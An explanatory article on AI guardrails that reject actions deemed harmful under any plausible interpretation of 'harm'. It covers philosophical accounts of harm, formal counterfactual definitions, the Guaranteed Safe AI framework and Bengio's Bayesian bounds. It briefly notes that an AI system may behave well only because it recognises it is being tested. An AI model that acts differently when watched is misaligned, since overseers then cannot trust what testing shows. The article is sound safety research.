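# Guarding against every plausible interpretation of "harm" instead of specifying human values

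## What does it mean to guard against every interpretation of harm?

AI systems that recommend treatments, drive cars or send messages can hurt people, so AI safety researchers have looked for ways to make them refuse harmful actions. The obvious way is to define harm and check every action against the definition, but philosophers have argued for decades over what that definition should be and have not agreed on one. Some researchers therefore propose that a system consider several precise interpretations of "harm" and refuse an action if it is too risky under any interpretation the system still considers plausible. In *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, for instance, Yoshua Bengio proposes that an AI consider all the plausible interpretations of harm that the record of human culture supports.

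A *guardrail* is a check that accepts or rejects each proposed action before the system carries it out. An *interpretation* is a precise definition of harm, and the *plausible set* contains the interpretations that remain credible given the system's evidence. The *threshold* is the highest probability of harm allowed for an action. One rule a guardrail can apply is the *worst-case rule*, which rejects an action if any interpretation in the plausible set gives it a probability of harm above the threshold.

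People disagree about what counts as "harm" for several reasons. The word is vague, and *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) points to edge cases in which people dispute whether anyone was harmed. The word also has rival definitions, which give different answers even in cases that are not borderline. People who accept the same definition may still disagree because they expect different things of one another. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) gives the example of a customer who leaves no tip. Americans may well think that the customer has harmed the waiter, because American waiters depend on tips for much of their income. In European countries where nobody expects a tip, the same act harms no one. Differing expectations also divide people over whether a doctor who ends the life of a patient in great pain has harmed the patient.

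Lawmakers have faced this problem too. According to Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), the European Union's draft AI Act used "harm" or "harmful" more than 25 times. The European Commission recorded that stakeholders had asked for a definition.

All of this is uncertainty about meaning, which differs from uncertainty about facts. A doctor who does not know whether a drug will give a patient a rash can run an allergy test. *A Hybrid Account of Harm* (Unruh, 2022) describes a football player who twists her ankle while scoring an important goal and receives a bonus for the goal. We know that she has a sore ankle, more money, and on balance a better life than if she had missed. Philosophers call the twisted ankle a *pro tanto* harm, meaning a harm in one respect, but deny that she suffered harm overall. Examining her ankle would not tell us whether an instruction to "do no harm" refers to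 harm in one respect or harm overall.

Asking the people who wrote an instruction what they meant by "harm", or looking up how the relevant law uses the word, might settle whether a particular case counts. To that extent, the question of meaning becomes a factual question about people. But the writers may never have thought about such a case, or may have disagreed about it, and then there is no answer to find.

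If a system reports a 4% chance of harm, that could mean that four patients in a hundred will suffer something everybody would call harm. It could also mean that every patient is certain to undergo something that counts as harm only under an interpretation that the system gives a weight of 4%. A hospital would want to respond to these two situations differently.

### Three accounts of harm

Most of the philosophical debate concerns three accounts of harm. On the *counterfactual comparative* account, an event harms a person overall if they would have been better off without it, that is, in the closest possible world where it does not occur (Hanna 2015, *Harm*). On the *temporal comparative* account, a person suffers harm by being worse off than before. On the *non-comparative* account, a person suffers harm simply by being in a bad state.

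Unruh describes an ordinary medical case in which a terminally ill patient is getting rapidly worse. Her doctor cannot stop the decline, but gives her a drug that slows it slightly and eases her suffering. On the counterfactual account, the drug does her no harm, since she would have fared worse without it. On the temporal account, she has suffered harm, because she is worse off after the drug than before it. On the non-comparative account, she suffers harm because she is badly off, which was already true before the doctor gave her the drug.

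Unruh defends the temporal verdict by separating harm, a state that a person is in, from *harming*, an act that brings such a state about. On this view, the patient does suffer harm, but it would be absurd to blame the doctor's drug for it, and the temporal account of harm does not do so. The distinction matters for AI systems because a guardrail has to judge acts. If it checked only whether a person would be in a harmed state after the action, without testing how the action contributed, it would forbid the drug.

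None of the three accounts is merely a stricter version of another. A professor with a very high IQ takes a drug that costs her a few points: she is worse off than before, and worse off than she would have been, yet by no ordinary standard badly off. A patient born with a painful condition is badly off but has never been better, so the temporal account finds no harm. A third patient is on the point of recovery when a doctor gives a drug that prolongs the illness. The counterfactual account classes the drug as harmful at once. The temporal account struggles, because the patient is no worse off than an hour earlier. (Unruh's answer is that the right comparison is with the patient's health before the illness.)

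Unruh's solution combines two of the accounts, so that a person suffers harm if their welfare falls below a fixed floor or their well-being falls below its earlier level. A worst-case rule over these two accounts works in much the same way. Unruh wants a single theory that classifies every case correctly and therefore leaves out the counterfactual account, but a designer who worries more about missing a harm than about rejecting a harmless action has a reason to include it.

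According to Immerman's *The Worse Than Nothing Account of Harm and the Preemption Problem*, philosophers still most often regard the counterfactual account as the most promising. The preemption problem arises when one cause acts before another that would have had the same effect. In a well-known example by the philosopher Ben Bradley, Batman drops dead of a heart attack, and a millisecond later a flaming cannonball hits his body. The cannonball would have killed him anyway. The counterfactual account measures the harm of the heart attack by comparing Batman's actual condition with his condition had the heart attack not happened. In that case the cannonball would have killed him, which is equally bad, so the account implies that the heart attack was harmless.

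This problem is more practical than it looks. Beckers and colleagues imagine a military drone that mistakes a refugee camp for a rebel camp and bombs it. Rebels next door were about to kill all the refugees. A guardrail built on the plain counterfactual test would allow the bombing, because the refugees would have died anyway and so would not count as harmed.

### Formal definitions

A decision procedure needs a measure of harm that a computer can calculate. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) turns the counterfactual account into a formula. It describes the world with a structural causal model, a set of variables together with equations that determine each variable from its causes and random noise. Changing the treatment in the model while keeping the noise the same shows what would have happened to the same patient under a different treatment.

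Their opening example shows why this is worth doing. A disease kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom survive anyway, so 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 80% recover. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. The recovery rates are the same, so a system that learns only from outcomes cannot choose between the treatments. But half of the patients Treatment 2 kills, or 0.2 × 0.5 = 10% of all patients, would have lived without it. Treatment 1 causes no such deaths.

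Richens and colleagues measure harm against a *default action*, here giving no treatment. Let U stand for the patient's utility, a number for how well things go from the patient's point of view. The harm of an action, given its outcome, is the expected value of

max{0, U(under the default action) − U(as things turned out)}.

Taking the maximum with zero ignores the possibilities in which the default would have gone worse, so a benefit to one patient cannot cancel an injury to another. The system then chooses the action with the highest expected value of U − λh, where h is the harm and λ sets how much extra weight harm receives. When λ is zero, causing an extra unit of harm weighs the same as forgoing a unit of benefit.

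One test of this used a statistical model of the drug aripiprazole, fitted to pooled results from randomised trials. With λ at 100, the best dose fell from 19.3 to 17.3 milligrams a day. Near the dose with the greatest effect, giving up 2% of the benefit removed 90% of the harm in the model. These results are calculations, and no patient took the adjusted doses, but they suggest that a system with no separate term for harm may cause a lot of it for very little gain.

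Richens and colleagues also proved a more general result that bears on whether a system can be taught about harm from examples alone. They call an objective *factual* if it depends only on the circumstances, the action and the outcome, and not on what would have happened otherwise. A score learned from human feedback is normally factual. An action is needlessly harmful if another action offers at least as much expected utility with less expected harm. The theorem shows that, under mild conditions on the patient's utility, every factual objective will favour a needlessly harmful action after some change in how outcomes arise, even if the system retrains in the new conditions. It shows only that such a change exists, not how likely one is, and it relies on the counterfactual definition of harm, so it need not trouble someone who rejects that definition.

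Beckers and colleagues take another route. Their model contains a variable for the outcome, a utility between 0 and 1 for each possible outcome, and a *default utility*, which represents how well off the person ought to be or could expect to be. An event harms someone when two conditions hold:

- H1: the utility of the actual outcome is below the default utility.
- H2: the event, as against some alternative, caused this outcome in place of a better one.

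A further condition, H3, marks off *strict* harm: the alternative would not in fact have led to something even worse.

The verdict in Batman's case depends on how "caused" is defined. Beckers and colleagues use a definition of causation, due to Halpern and Judea Pearl, that allows holding other variables at their actual values while changing the event in question. In the actual events, the cannonball does not kill Batman because he is already dead. With that fact held fixed, Batman would live without the heart attack. So the heart attack caused his death, and if the default is that he stays alive, it harmed him.

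The default utility deals with a different objection to the counterfactual account, that it confuses harming with failing to benefit. Suppose Batman thinks of giving Robin a set of golf clubs but then keeps them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so the counterfactual account implausibly implies that Batman has harmed him. If the default is "no clubs", H1 fails and there is no harm. But suppose instead that Batman is a professional golfer, and that Robin has been his caddy for years and has received new clubs at the start of every season. Then the natural default is "clubs", and keeping them does harm Robin. The two stories have the same causal structure and the same utilities, and differ only in the default.

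Judgement also enters in deciding which options were available, as an accident with a self-driving car shows. The car is eight seconds from hitting a stationary vehicle on a motorway. Its driver, Bob, would need ten seconds to take over, so the car steers into the safety fence and injures him. Beckers and colleagues give the fence a utility of 0.5, the collision 0 and an escape without injury 1. The manufacturer lists two options, the fence or doing nothing. With those options the car harmed Bob but did not strictly harm him, because doing nothing would have been worse. Bob adds a third option, alerting him, and insists that he would have swerved to safety. If he is right, the car strictly harmed him. Beckers and colleagues acknowledge that the formal definition cannot decide between the manufacturer and Bob, but it does show that their disagreement is about which options were available.

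Each team has criticised the other's definition. Under the definition of Richens and colleagues, an agent that takes the default action never does harm. But a doctor who follows the clinical guidelines may prescribe the standard medicine and cause a rare allergic reaction far worse than the original complaint. If following the guidelines is the default, the definition puts the harm at zero, which Beckers and colleagues find plainly wrong. Richens and colleagues answer that the rival definition attributes harm to harmless actions in some cases, and that it can be computed only in small models, so it cannot be applied to their own dosing example. Beckers and colleagues concede the computational point in principle but expect the models that matter in practice to be small.

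The counterfactual approach is still in use. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wu and Shi, 2026) uses it to train systems that learn from reward over a series of decisions. In one example, four patients each receive surgery or medication at two points in time. Surgery both times gives the highest total outcome, 30, but in half of the cases the patient does worse than on medication. Surgery followed by medication gives 29 and lowers the rate of harm to one quarter.

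Estimating that rate from real records, however, requires knowing how the two outcomes are related within a single patient, and no patient ever has both. Li and colleagues have to assume a value for the correlation, and they advise users to try a range of values. So a designer who has settled on a definition may still face a factual question they cannot answer from patient records.

Formal definitions of harm depend on defaults, which makes it hard to treat any of them as the single definition. Richens and colleagues need a default action and Beckers and colleagues need a default utility, and neither team gives a method for choosing it in every case. Each formula is better regarded as a family of interpretations, one for each choice of default. For example, a guardrail for restaurant customers that covered both the American and the European view of tipping would run the same formula twice,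 with a different default each time.

In 2012 Bradley drew the more drastic conclusion that the notion of harm is "a Frankensteinian jumble" and should be replaced with better-behaved concepts. According to de Villiers-Botha's summary in *Harm* (2017), he considered the counterfactual account the most plausible one available but thought it failed because it cannot handle omissions (such as the golf clubs) or pre-emption. No rival account had won acceptance either.

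Others have resisted Bradley's challenge. Hanna defends the counterfactual account as it stands, and Immerman defends a modified version. Rabenberg (2015), in *Harm*, rejects several accounts in favour of a new one, and *Doing Away with Skepticism about Harm* (2025) takes up the challenge again. Causal models seem to solve the pre-emption problem, which was half of Bradley's case. The golf clubs example is harder, because the default that resolves it has to come from outside the theory.

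If Bradley is right that no single account will do, that is a reason to keep several, because they fail in different cases. In another of Unruh's cases, Al breaks Tim's nose, but somebody else would have broken it if Al hadn't. The counterfactual account wrongly implies that Al didn't harm Tim. The temporal account counts the broken nose as a harm because Tim's nose was intact that morning, so a guardrail that uses both accounts will too. However, the guardrail also accumulates every account's false positives. If the plausible set includes the plain counterfactual account, the worst-case rule treats Batman's decision to keep his own golf clubs as a harm to Robin, even if no other account in the set counts it as one.

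### Value loading and the safety specification

Trying to define harm is part of a larger project called *value loading*, which aims to give an AI system a full and correct account of what people value so that the system can pursue it. Such an account would make a separate definition of harm unnecessary, because the system could use it to identify what damages the things people care about.

Work on learning such an account from data gives little reason to expect success soon. The most common approach infers a reward function, which scores outcomes, from human choices or ratings. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that most kinds of data, even in unlimited quantity, fit many different reward functions, and that the inference is sensitive to assumptions about how people's behaviour reflects their preferences. They add that the resulting function is usually too opaque for anybody to inspect.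 Simple stand-ins for harm have a different problem, known as Goodhart's law. A measure that tracks harm well in ordinary circumstances may stop doing so once a capable system optimises for it.

Guaranteed Safe AI, a framework from Dalrymple and colleagues, requires less than a full account of human values, but it also requires a proof or a numerical bound. It has three parts. A *world model* describes how the AI system's outputs affect the world, including how uncertain those effects are. A *safety specification* states which effects are unacceptable. A *verifier* uses the world model to prove that the system meets the specification, or to put an upper limit on the probability that it does not. For a hospital assistant, the world model might predict how a change of dose affects a patient's kidneys, the specification might cap the acceptable chance of kidney damage, and the verifier would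 check the proposed dose against that cap. A mistake in the world model or an important omission from the specification undermines the guarantee.

A safety specification differs from most reward functions in that a system must be able to satisfy it completely. Once the chance of kidney damage is under the cap, there is nothing further to maximise. Dalrymple and colleagues grade specifications by how much safety each kind would bring if it worked:

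- Level 0: no specification.
- Level 1: human judges assess the system by their intuitions and preferences.
- Level 2: a specification in ordinary language, which an opaque AI system interprets.
- Level 3: hand-written formal specifications for a few properties that are fairly easy to formalise.
- Level 4: a specification in formal logic, with neural networks that connect certain human concepts to physical conditions.
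- Level 5: a specification assembled from parts that an AI system writes and humans audit.
- Level 6: hand-written formal specifications for broad safety properties that take great effort to express.
- Level 7: a complete encoding of everything that humans might want, in every context.

Level 7 amounts to value loading, which the conservative approach is meant to make unnecessary. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss "conservative" conditions that are sufficient but not necessary for safety, and that many safe systems would fail. They also allow a set of specifications, or a probability distribution over specifications, in place of a single one, because an adequate specification is difficult to write. A set of plausible interpretations of harm could serve as such a set. It could include interpretations from different levels, such as a hand-written limit on drug doses and a learned concept of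 distress.

Guarding against every plausible interpretation of harm may be easier than value loading because the system can reject an action if it counts as harmful under even one interpretation. The system doesn't need to know which interpretation is correct, how the patient weighs health against privacy, or anything about the good things in life that the action doesn't affect. It would need to know all of that to pursue people's values on their behalf. This advantage holds only if each serious harm counts as harm under at least one interpretation in the set, and someone still has to decide which interpretations to include.

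### Fixing, averaging and the worst case

Suppose an assistant in a hospital can remind a patient about an appointment, adjust the dose of a drug, or share the patient's record with the family. The hospital has told it to do no harm, and its evidence leaves three interpretations of harm open. The narrowest includes only bodily injury. A wider one also includes anything that leaves the patient worse off than they would have been without the action, such as a family quarrel. The widest adds any breach of the patient's wishes. The assistant gives these interpretations weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the threshold is 0.05. All the numbers are invented.

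| Action | Bodily injury (0.6) | Worse off (0.3) | Breach of wishes (0.1) | Weighted average | Highest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send reminder | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.01 | 0.0022 | 0.01 |
| Adjust dose | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.024 | 0.03 |
| Share record | 0.001 | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.043 | 0.30 |

One approach is to use the most likely interpretation of harm and ignore the others. If harm means only bodily injury, all three actions pass. Sharing the record looks exactly as safe as the reminder and twenty times safer than the change of dose, because sharing a file doesn't physically injure anyone.

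Averaging uses all three interpretations. For sharing the record, the average is 0.6 × 0.001 + 0.3 × 0.04 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.0426. That is higher than the average for either other action but still below the 0.05 threshold, so all three actions pass again. The worst-case rule uses only the highest value in each row. The reminder and the dose stay under 0.05, but the assistant rejects sharing the record because it reaches 0.30 on the widest interpretation.

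Averaging reflects the evidence, since the assistant thinks it only 10% likely that a breach of wishes is the kind of harm the hospital meant. But the average depends heavily on that weight. If the weight rises from 0.10 to 0.13 and the other two stay in proportion, the average for sharing climbs to 0.051, above the threshold. It is hard to imagine evidence about the meaning of a word that could distinguish 0.10 from 0.13. Under the worst-case rule, the weight makes no difference as long as the interpretation stays in the plausible set.

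That condition brings back some of the trouble. If the assistant took seriously only interpretations with a weight of at least 0.15, it would exclude breach of wishes, the highest remaining value for sharing would be 0.04, and the record would go to the family. The worst-case rule therefore doesn't depend on the exact weights of the interpretations it includes, but its result can change abruptly when one is added or removed. The threshold for blocking an action matters just as much. If it were 0.025 instead of 0.05, the worst-case rule would also block the change of dose (0.03), while averaging would narrowly allow it (0.024).

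The example also separates uncertainty about facts from uncertainty about what counts as harm. The 0.30 mostly reflects uncertainty about whether this patient would object, which the assistant could resolve by asking. If the patient agrees to the disclosure, and a family quarrel remains as unlikely as before, the 0.30 falls to about 0.04, the chance of ending up worse off, which the widest interpretation also counts as harm. That is just under the threshold, so sharing now passes under the worst-case rule too. The patient's answer doesn't settle whether a breach of wishes is a harm, but under the worst-case rule the assistant can act well without settling that.

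The hospital case is simpler than most because its three interpretations are nested. Each counts everything the narrower ones count and more, so the worst-case rule gives the same verdicts as the widest interpretation. The philosophical accounts are not nested in this way, and no single one of them covers everything the others count as harm. The professor's lost IQ points are a harm on the comparative accounts but not on the non-comparative one, while being born in pain is a harm on the non-comparative account but not on the temporal one. Interpretations may differ in what *What Is Harming?* (2021) calls the *currency* of harm, the thing that an act damages, such as the body or the person's well-being. They may also differ in its *measure*, which is how the damage has to relate to the act.

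When interpretations cross, a rule that guards against every interpretation separately can also allow a combined chance of harm above its threshold. Suppose an action has a 0.04 chance of harm on one interpretation and a 0.04 chance on another, and the two harms never occur together. The chance of harm on at least one interpretation is then 0.08. The worst-case rule still allows the action, because it tests the interpretations one at a time and neither chance exceeds the threshold of 0.05. A designer who wanted to cap the combined chance would need a stricter rule.

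## How does a Bayesian guardrail bound harm when its meaning is uncertain?

In the last example, the hospital assistant's three interpretations of harm and their weights were invented. A working guardrail needs a source for both. In his February 2024 proposal, Bengio suggests learning them from data by Bayesian inference, which revises the probabilities of competing hypotheses as evidence comes in.

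Each hypothesis is a *theory* that describes how the world produces the data the system observes and gives the probability that an action will do harm. It therefore combines a view of the facts with an interpretation of "harm". Each theory starts with a *prior*, its probability before any data arrive. Its *posterior*, its probability given the data, is the prior multiplied by the probability the theory assigned to the data, rescaled so that the posteriors of all the theories add up to 1.

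Bengio would write the theories as computer programs and favour short ones, giving a theory of L bits a prior proportional to 2^−L. The data would include all of human culture. He advises against asking people to label examples of harm, because a system could too easily fit the examples without learning the concept. People could instead describe the harm they care about in ordinary language, through a democratic process or with a document such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

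The guardrail then applies a form of the worst-case rule to the theories that the data leave plausible, and rejects an action if any of them predicts major harm, such as people's deaths. Bengio argues that the correct theory must be one of these because it is the best account of the data. If the correct theory predicts major harm, the guardrail will therefore reject the action.

Bengio's written test is slightly different. It rejects an action if any theory's posterior *multiplied by* its harm probability exceeds the threshold. Suppose a theory with a posterior of 0.04 gives an action a 0.90 chance of killing someone. The product is 0.036, so the action passes at a threshold of 0.05, even though the theory is far from absurd. The product also depends on how finely the designer divides the theories. If this theory were split into four variants with posteriors of 0.01 each, each product would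 be 0.009.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, worked out more carefully how plausibility should enter the rule. They use the example of a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the data equally well. One member has the correct theory, but nobody knows which. If nine of ten members see no risk in an action and the tenth gives it a 40% chance of harm, the equally weighted average is 4%, which is a tenth of the true risk if the tenth member is right. The highest estimate, 40%, is at least as high as the correct member's, whoever that is.

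Real theories are not equally plausible, and a guardrail that rejected every action that is harmful under some conceivable theory would reject everything. Bengio and colleagues prove two bounds that handle this problem differently, one for independent data and one for data of any kind. Both would apply to each action in its context while the system is running. Bengio points out in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* that tests before release are only spot checks, and an AI system may behave well only because it recognises that it is being tested.

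### Independent data

Suppose that the observations are independent draws from one unchanging source, like patients picked at random from a fixed population. Suppose also that the system has a finite or countably infinite list of theories, that the true theory is on the list with a prior above zero, and that no two theories give the same probabilities to the observations. Then the posterior of the true theory approaches 1 as the data accumulate, so after some number of observations, N, it remains the highest on the list.

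Write p for a theory's posterior and h for the harm probability it gives to the action. The guardrail picks the theory with the largest product p × h, which can be called the cautious theory. It then compares that theory's h, and not the product, with the threshold. Proposition 3.3 of the paper states that after N observations the cautious theory's h is at least as high as the true theory's. The proof takes two steps:

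1. The cautious theory has the largest product, so p(cautious) × h(cautious) ≥ p(true) × h(true).
2. After N observations p(true) ≥ p(cautious), so putting p(true) in place of p(cautious) can only increase the left-hand side. That gives p(true) × h(cautious) ≥ p(true) × h(true), and dividing by p(true) gives h(cautious) ≥ h(true).

The problem is that nobody knows N. Suppose a false theory has a posterior of 0.98 and gives the action a harm probability of 0.03, while the true theory has a posterior of 0.02 and gives it 0.90. The guardrail picks the false theory because its product of posterior and harm probability is larger (0.0294 versus 0.018). It then reports a bound of 0.03, when the real risk is thirty times higher.

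How long this can last depends on how different the theories' predictions are. Suppose that 10% of patients get a certain side effect and a false theory puts the figure at 11%. Each patient then shifts the odds towards the true theory by a factor of about 1.0005 on average, and it takes nearly 9,000 patients to shift them by a factor of 100. (The logarithm of the odds grows at a rate equal to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.)

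The true theory must also be among those the system considers. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a fair coin and a system that considers only two theories, one that the coin is biased towards heads and the other that it is equally biased towards tails. The posterior swings between the two theories forever, coming arbitrarily close to certainty in each infinitely often. If the two theories disagreed about harm, the guardrail's decisions could keep changing too.

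### Data of any kind

An AI system that acts in the world changes what it will observe next, so its data are not independent draws from a fixed source. The posterior probability of the true theory may therefore never approach 1. But it is unlikely to fall very far, and the more general bound relies on this.

The argument concerns W, which is 1 divided by the posterior probability of the true theory. Suppose two theories of a coin each have a prior of 0.5, so W starts at 2. The true theory gives heads a probability of 0.5, and the false one gives it 0.9. If the coin lands heads, the true theory's posterior falls to 0.25/0.70, or about 0.36, and W rises to 2.8. If it lands tails, the posterior rises to 0.25/0.30, or about 0.83, and W falls to 1.2. Because the true theory makes heads and tails equally likely, the expected value of W after the toss is (2.8 + 1.2)/2 = 2, the same as before the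 toss.

Bengio and colleagues prove that W is a *supermartingale*, a process that never rises in expectation, whatever the theories are. They compare it to a share that nobody can expect to make money by holding. The chance that the share will ever reach twenty times its purchase price is at most one in twenty, since otherwise a buyer could expect a profit by waiting for that price and selling. Ville's inequality generalizes this. Applied to W, it gives their Proposition 4.2: for any δ between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior of the true theory never falls below δ times its prior. With a prior of 0.2 and δ at 0.05, there is at least a 95% chance that the posterior never falls below 0.01.

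This limit can hardly be improved without further assumptions. Suppose that a false theory assigns probability 1 to the first observation being a 1, the true theory assigns it 0.05, and the two make identical predictions after that. One time in twenty, the first observation is a 1. A true theory with a prior of 0.2 then drops to a posterior of about 0.012, and no later evidence raises it again.

The guardrail can therefore keep the true theory in its plausible set by making the set large enough. Bengio and colleagues define the set with a number α between 0 and 1. They rank the theories from highest to lowest posterior and keep a running total of the posteriors. A theory belongs to the set if its posterior is at least α times the running total up to and including that theory. The most probable theory always qualifies, so the set is never empty. A fixed cut-off could leave the set empty, because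 with enough theories every posterior might fall below it.

Proposition 4.5 gives the bound. If α is smaller than δ times the prior of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true harm probability is no higher than the highest harm probability in the plausible set. This holds because, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's posterior always stays above α. Since the running total never exceeds 1, the true theory is then always in the plausible set, so the highest harm probability in the set is at least as high as the true one.

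The probability 1 − δ covers the whole life of the system. If δ is 0.05, there is at most a 5% chance that the bound ever fails for any action. A designer doesn't have to add up a separate 5% for every decision, which makes the result attractive for a guardrail that may check millions of actions.

### Five theories

The effect of α is easiest to see in an example. Five theories, with invented numbers, assess the same action:

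| Theory | Posterior | Running total | Posterior ÷ running total | Harm probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.000 | 0.001 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.85 | 0.294 | 0.02 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.105 | 0.30 |
| D | 0.04 | 0.99 | 0.040 | 0.90 |
| E | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.010 | 0.50 |

A theory is in the plausible set if its value in the fourth column is at least α. At α = 0.2, the set contains A and B, and the bound is 0.02. This is below the threshold of 0.05, so the guardrail allows the action. At α = 0.1, the set also includes C, which raises the bound to 0.30, so the guardrail rejects the action.

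Averaging can be more cautious than taking the worst case over a set. Weighting each theory's harm probability by its posterior gives an average of 0.0006 + 0.005 + 0.03 + 0.036 + 0.005 = 0.0766. That is above the threshold, so a guardrail that averaged would reject the action that the worst-case rule allows at α = 0.2. The worst-case rule allows it because the smaller set leaves out C, D and E, which together have a 15% chance of containing the right theory.

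Neither 0.2 nor 0.1 comes with a guarantee. If the true theory has a prior of 0.2 and the designer accepts a δ of 0.05, α must be below 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01. All five theories then count, and the bound is 0.90, which is 900 times the real risk if A is the true theory. The rule for independent data also gives 0.90 here, because D has the largest product.

Bengio and colleagues also prove a weaker bound (Proposition 4.3) that doesn't require a plausible set. The bound is the largest product of a theory's posterior and the probability of harm under that theory, divided by δ times the true theory's prior. Here it equals 0.036/0.01 = 3.6, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1.

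A prior of 0.2 is very high for a theory of how the world works. If the true theory had a prior of one in a million, with δ still at 0.05, α would have to be below one in twenty million. Even if the leading theory still had a posterior of 0.60, eight million other theories could share the remaining 0.40 equally, and each would count, so any one of them could block an action.

Under the prior that Bengio proposed in 2024, a theory would have to be no longer than about 20 bits, less than three characters of ordinary text, to start with a probability as high as one in a million (about 2^−20). A theory of 1,000 bits, about twenty words long, would start at roughly 10^−301. The theorem still holds for such a prior, but the guardrail would have to account for an enormous number of theories that the evidence has almost refuted.

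A designer can choose a larger α and give up the guarantee, as Bengio and colleagues did in some runs of a simulated gambling task. Or the designer can start with a shorter list of theories and give each a higher prior, which works only if the true theory is on that list. In either case, somebody needs a lower limit for the prior of an unidentified theory.

### Interpretations that predict the same data

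So far the theories could have differed about facts, the meaning of harm, or both. Theories that differ only about meaning may predict the same observations. The bound for independent data doesn't apply in that case, because it requires any two theories to predict different observations. The other bound doesn't have this requirement.

Suppose two theories make the same predictions about everything that will happen if the hospital assistant shares a patient's record with the family, and about everything anyone will say about it. They differ only in which outcomes they count as harms. The first counts anything that leaves the patient worse off, and puts the probability of harm from sharing at 0.04. The second also counts a breach of the patient's wishes, and puts the probability at 0.30. No observation can favour one theory over the other, so the ratio of their posteriors always equals the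 ratio of their priors.

If the priors are 0.9 and 0.1, the products are 0.9 × 0.04 = 0.036 for the narrower interpretation and 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.030 for the wider one. The rule for independent data therefore picks the narrower interpretation, gives a bound of 0.04, and allows the assistant to share the record. If the hospital meant the wider interpretation, the real figure is 0.30, and no amount of further data will correct the mistake. Averaging over the two interpretations would have given 0.066, which is closer to the real figure.

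The general bound does not require theories to differ in their predictions. Bengio and colleagues apply it to two theories that make the same predictions, one of which counts harm when it occurs and the other when somebody records it. In the hospital case, if δ is 0.05 and the wider interpretation has a prior of 0.1, α must be below 0.005. Both interpretations then stay in the plausible set, and the guardrail rejects sharing at 0.30.

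The proof requires only that the data come from the distribution the "true theory" describes. Two theories that disagree only about the meaning of a word describe the same distribution, so both can count as true. New data multiply their posteriors by the same factor, so if one stays above δ times its prior, the other does too. With probability at least 1 − δ, the plausible set therefore always contains *every* interpretation paired with the correct account of the facts, provided that α is below δ times the prior of each.

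A guardrail can protect people under several interpretations of harm at once, even if there is no fact about which one is right. The protection still depends on the prior of the whole theory, which combines an account of the facts with an interpretation. If the correct account of the facts has a prior of 0.2, and an interpretation has a weight of 0.1 given those facts, the combined prior is 0.02 and α has to be below 0.001. An interpretation left off the list has a prior of zero, so the guardrail gives no protection under it.

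### From a sentence to a random variable

Both theorems represent harm with a variable H that equals 1 if harm occurs and 0 if it does not, and they assume that every theory can assign H a probability. A person or a system must first translate an instruction such as "do no harm" into that variable. Bengio and colleagues list this translation among their open problems.

They give a formula that shows where the missing piece belongs. In the simplest case, a theory predicts the possible outcomes of an action, and a separate specification gives the probability that each outcome counts as harm. The harm probability of the action is the sum, over all outcomes, of

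(probability of the outcome) × (probability that the outcome counts as harm).

Suppose that sharing the record has a 4% chance of starting a family quarrel and a 26% chance of upsetting the patient without a quarrel. The probability of harm is 4% if only the quarrel counts as harm, and 30% if both outcomes count. A system can check its predicted chance of each outcome against what happens, but whether an outcome counts as harm depends on what the sentence means by "harm".

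Bengio and colleagues mention that a language model could supply the second factor, but might do so unreliably. They consider it impractical for people to label enough examples by hand. In an alternative from Bengio's earlier proposal, the system would learn to translate ordinary language into formal variables. Since most sentences allow more than one translation, the system would keep a probability distribution over the translations, and the posterior would include uncertainty about what "harm" means.

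Nobody has shown how a Bayesian guardrail can bound harm when the meaning of "harm" is so contested. One difficulty is that a theory can only be used to assess outcomes it represents. A medical model that predicts blood pressure and kidney function has no variable for whether the patient minds, so it cannot represent the widest interpretation of harm, however clearly the hospital explains it.

Another difficulty is that the evidence about meaning consists mostly of what people have written. American writers are more likely than European ones to describe a missing tip as a harm to the waiter. A system that learned from American newspapers might rate the American view so much more plausible that the European view dropped out of the set, and one that learned from European newspapers might drop the American view. The theory that best explains the whole record is that people use the word in different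 ways, but this does not settle which usage the system should apply. Unlike the two theories in the hospital example, these interpretations predict different texts, so the guarantee no longer covers all of them.

Mistakes in the translation are also hard to detect, because a theory that translates "harm" wrongly can predict every event correctly and still give the guardrail the wrong estimate of harm. By contrast, a theory that is wrong about kidney damage will sooner or later make a bad prediction.

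The other open problems on the list concern computation and excessive caution. Estimating the posterior is already very hard, and finding every theory in the plausible set is much harder. Bengio proposes to train a neural network that, given an action, suggests plausible theories on which the action would do harm, much as a person about to do something risky thinks of what could go wrong. If a thorough search finds none, the guardrail allows the action. A mathematical proof that no such theory exists would be better still. He expects the estimates to approach the exact posterior as computing power grows, even without more data, but more computing power alone would not settle what H stands for.

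Even a perfect definition of harm would not guarantee a perfect guardrail. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that a guard on a language model can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one only if an algorithm can decide whether an output breaks the policy. If no such algorithm exists, a guard that blocks everything forbidden must also block infinitely many permitted outputs. A guardrail based on an upper bound already accepts false alarms, so this result limits what anyone can promise about the guardrail but does not undermine the bound.

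### LawZero's later work

In June 2025, Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit in Montréal, to build what he calls Scientist AI, a system that explains and predicts without pursuing goals. LawZero intends it to serve, among other things, as a guardrail for AI agents. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed account so far, and it directly addresses the problem of turning sentences into variables.

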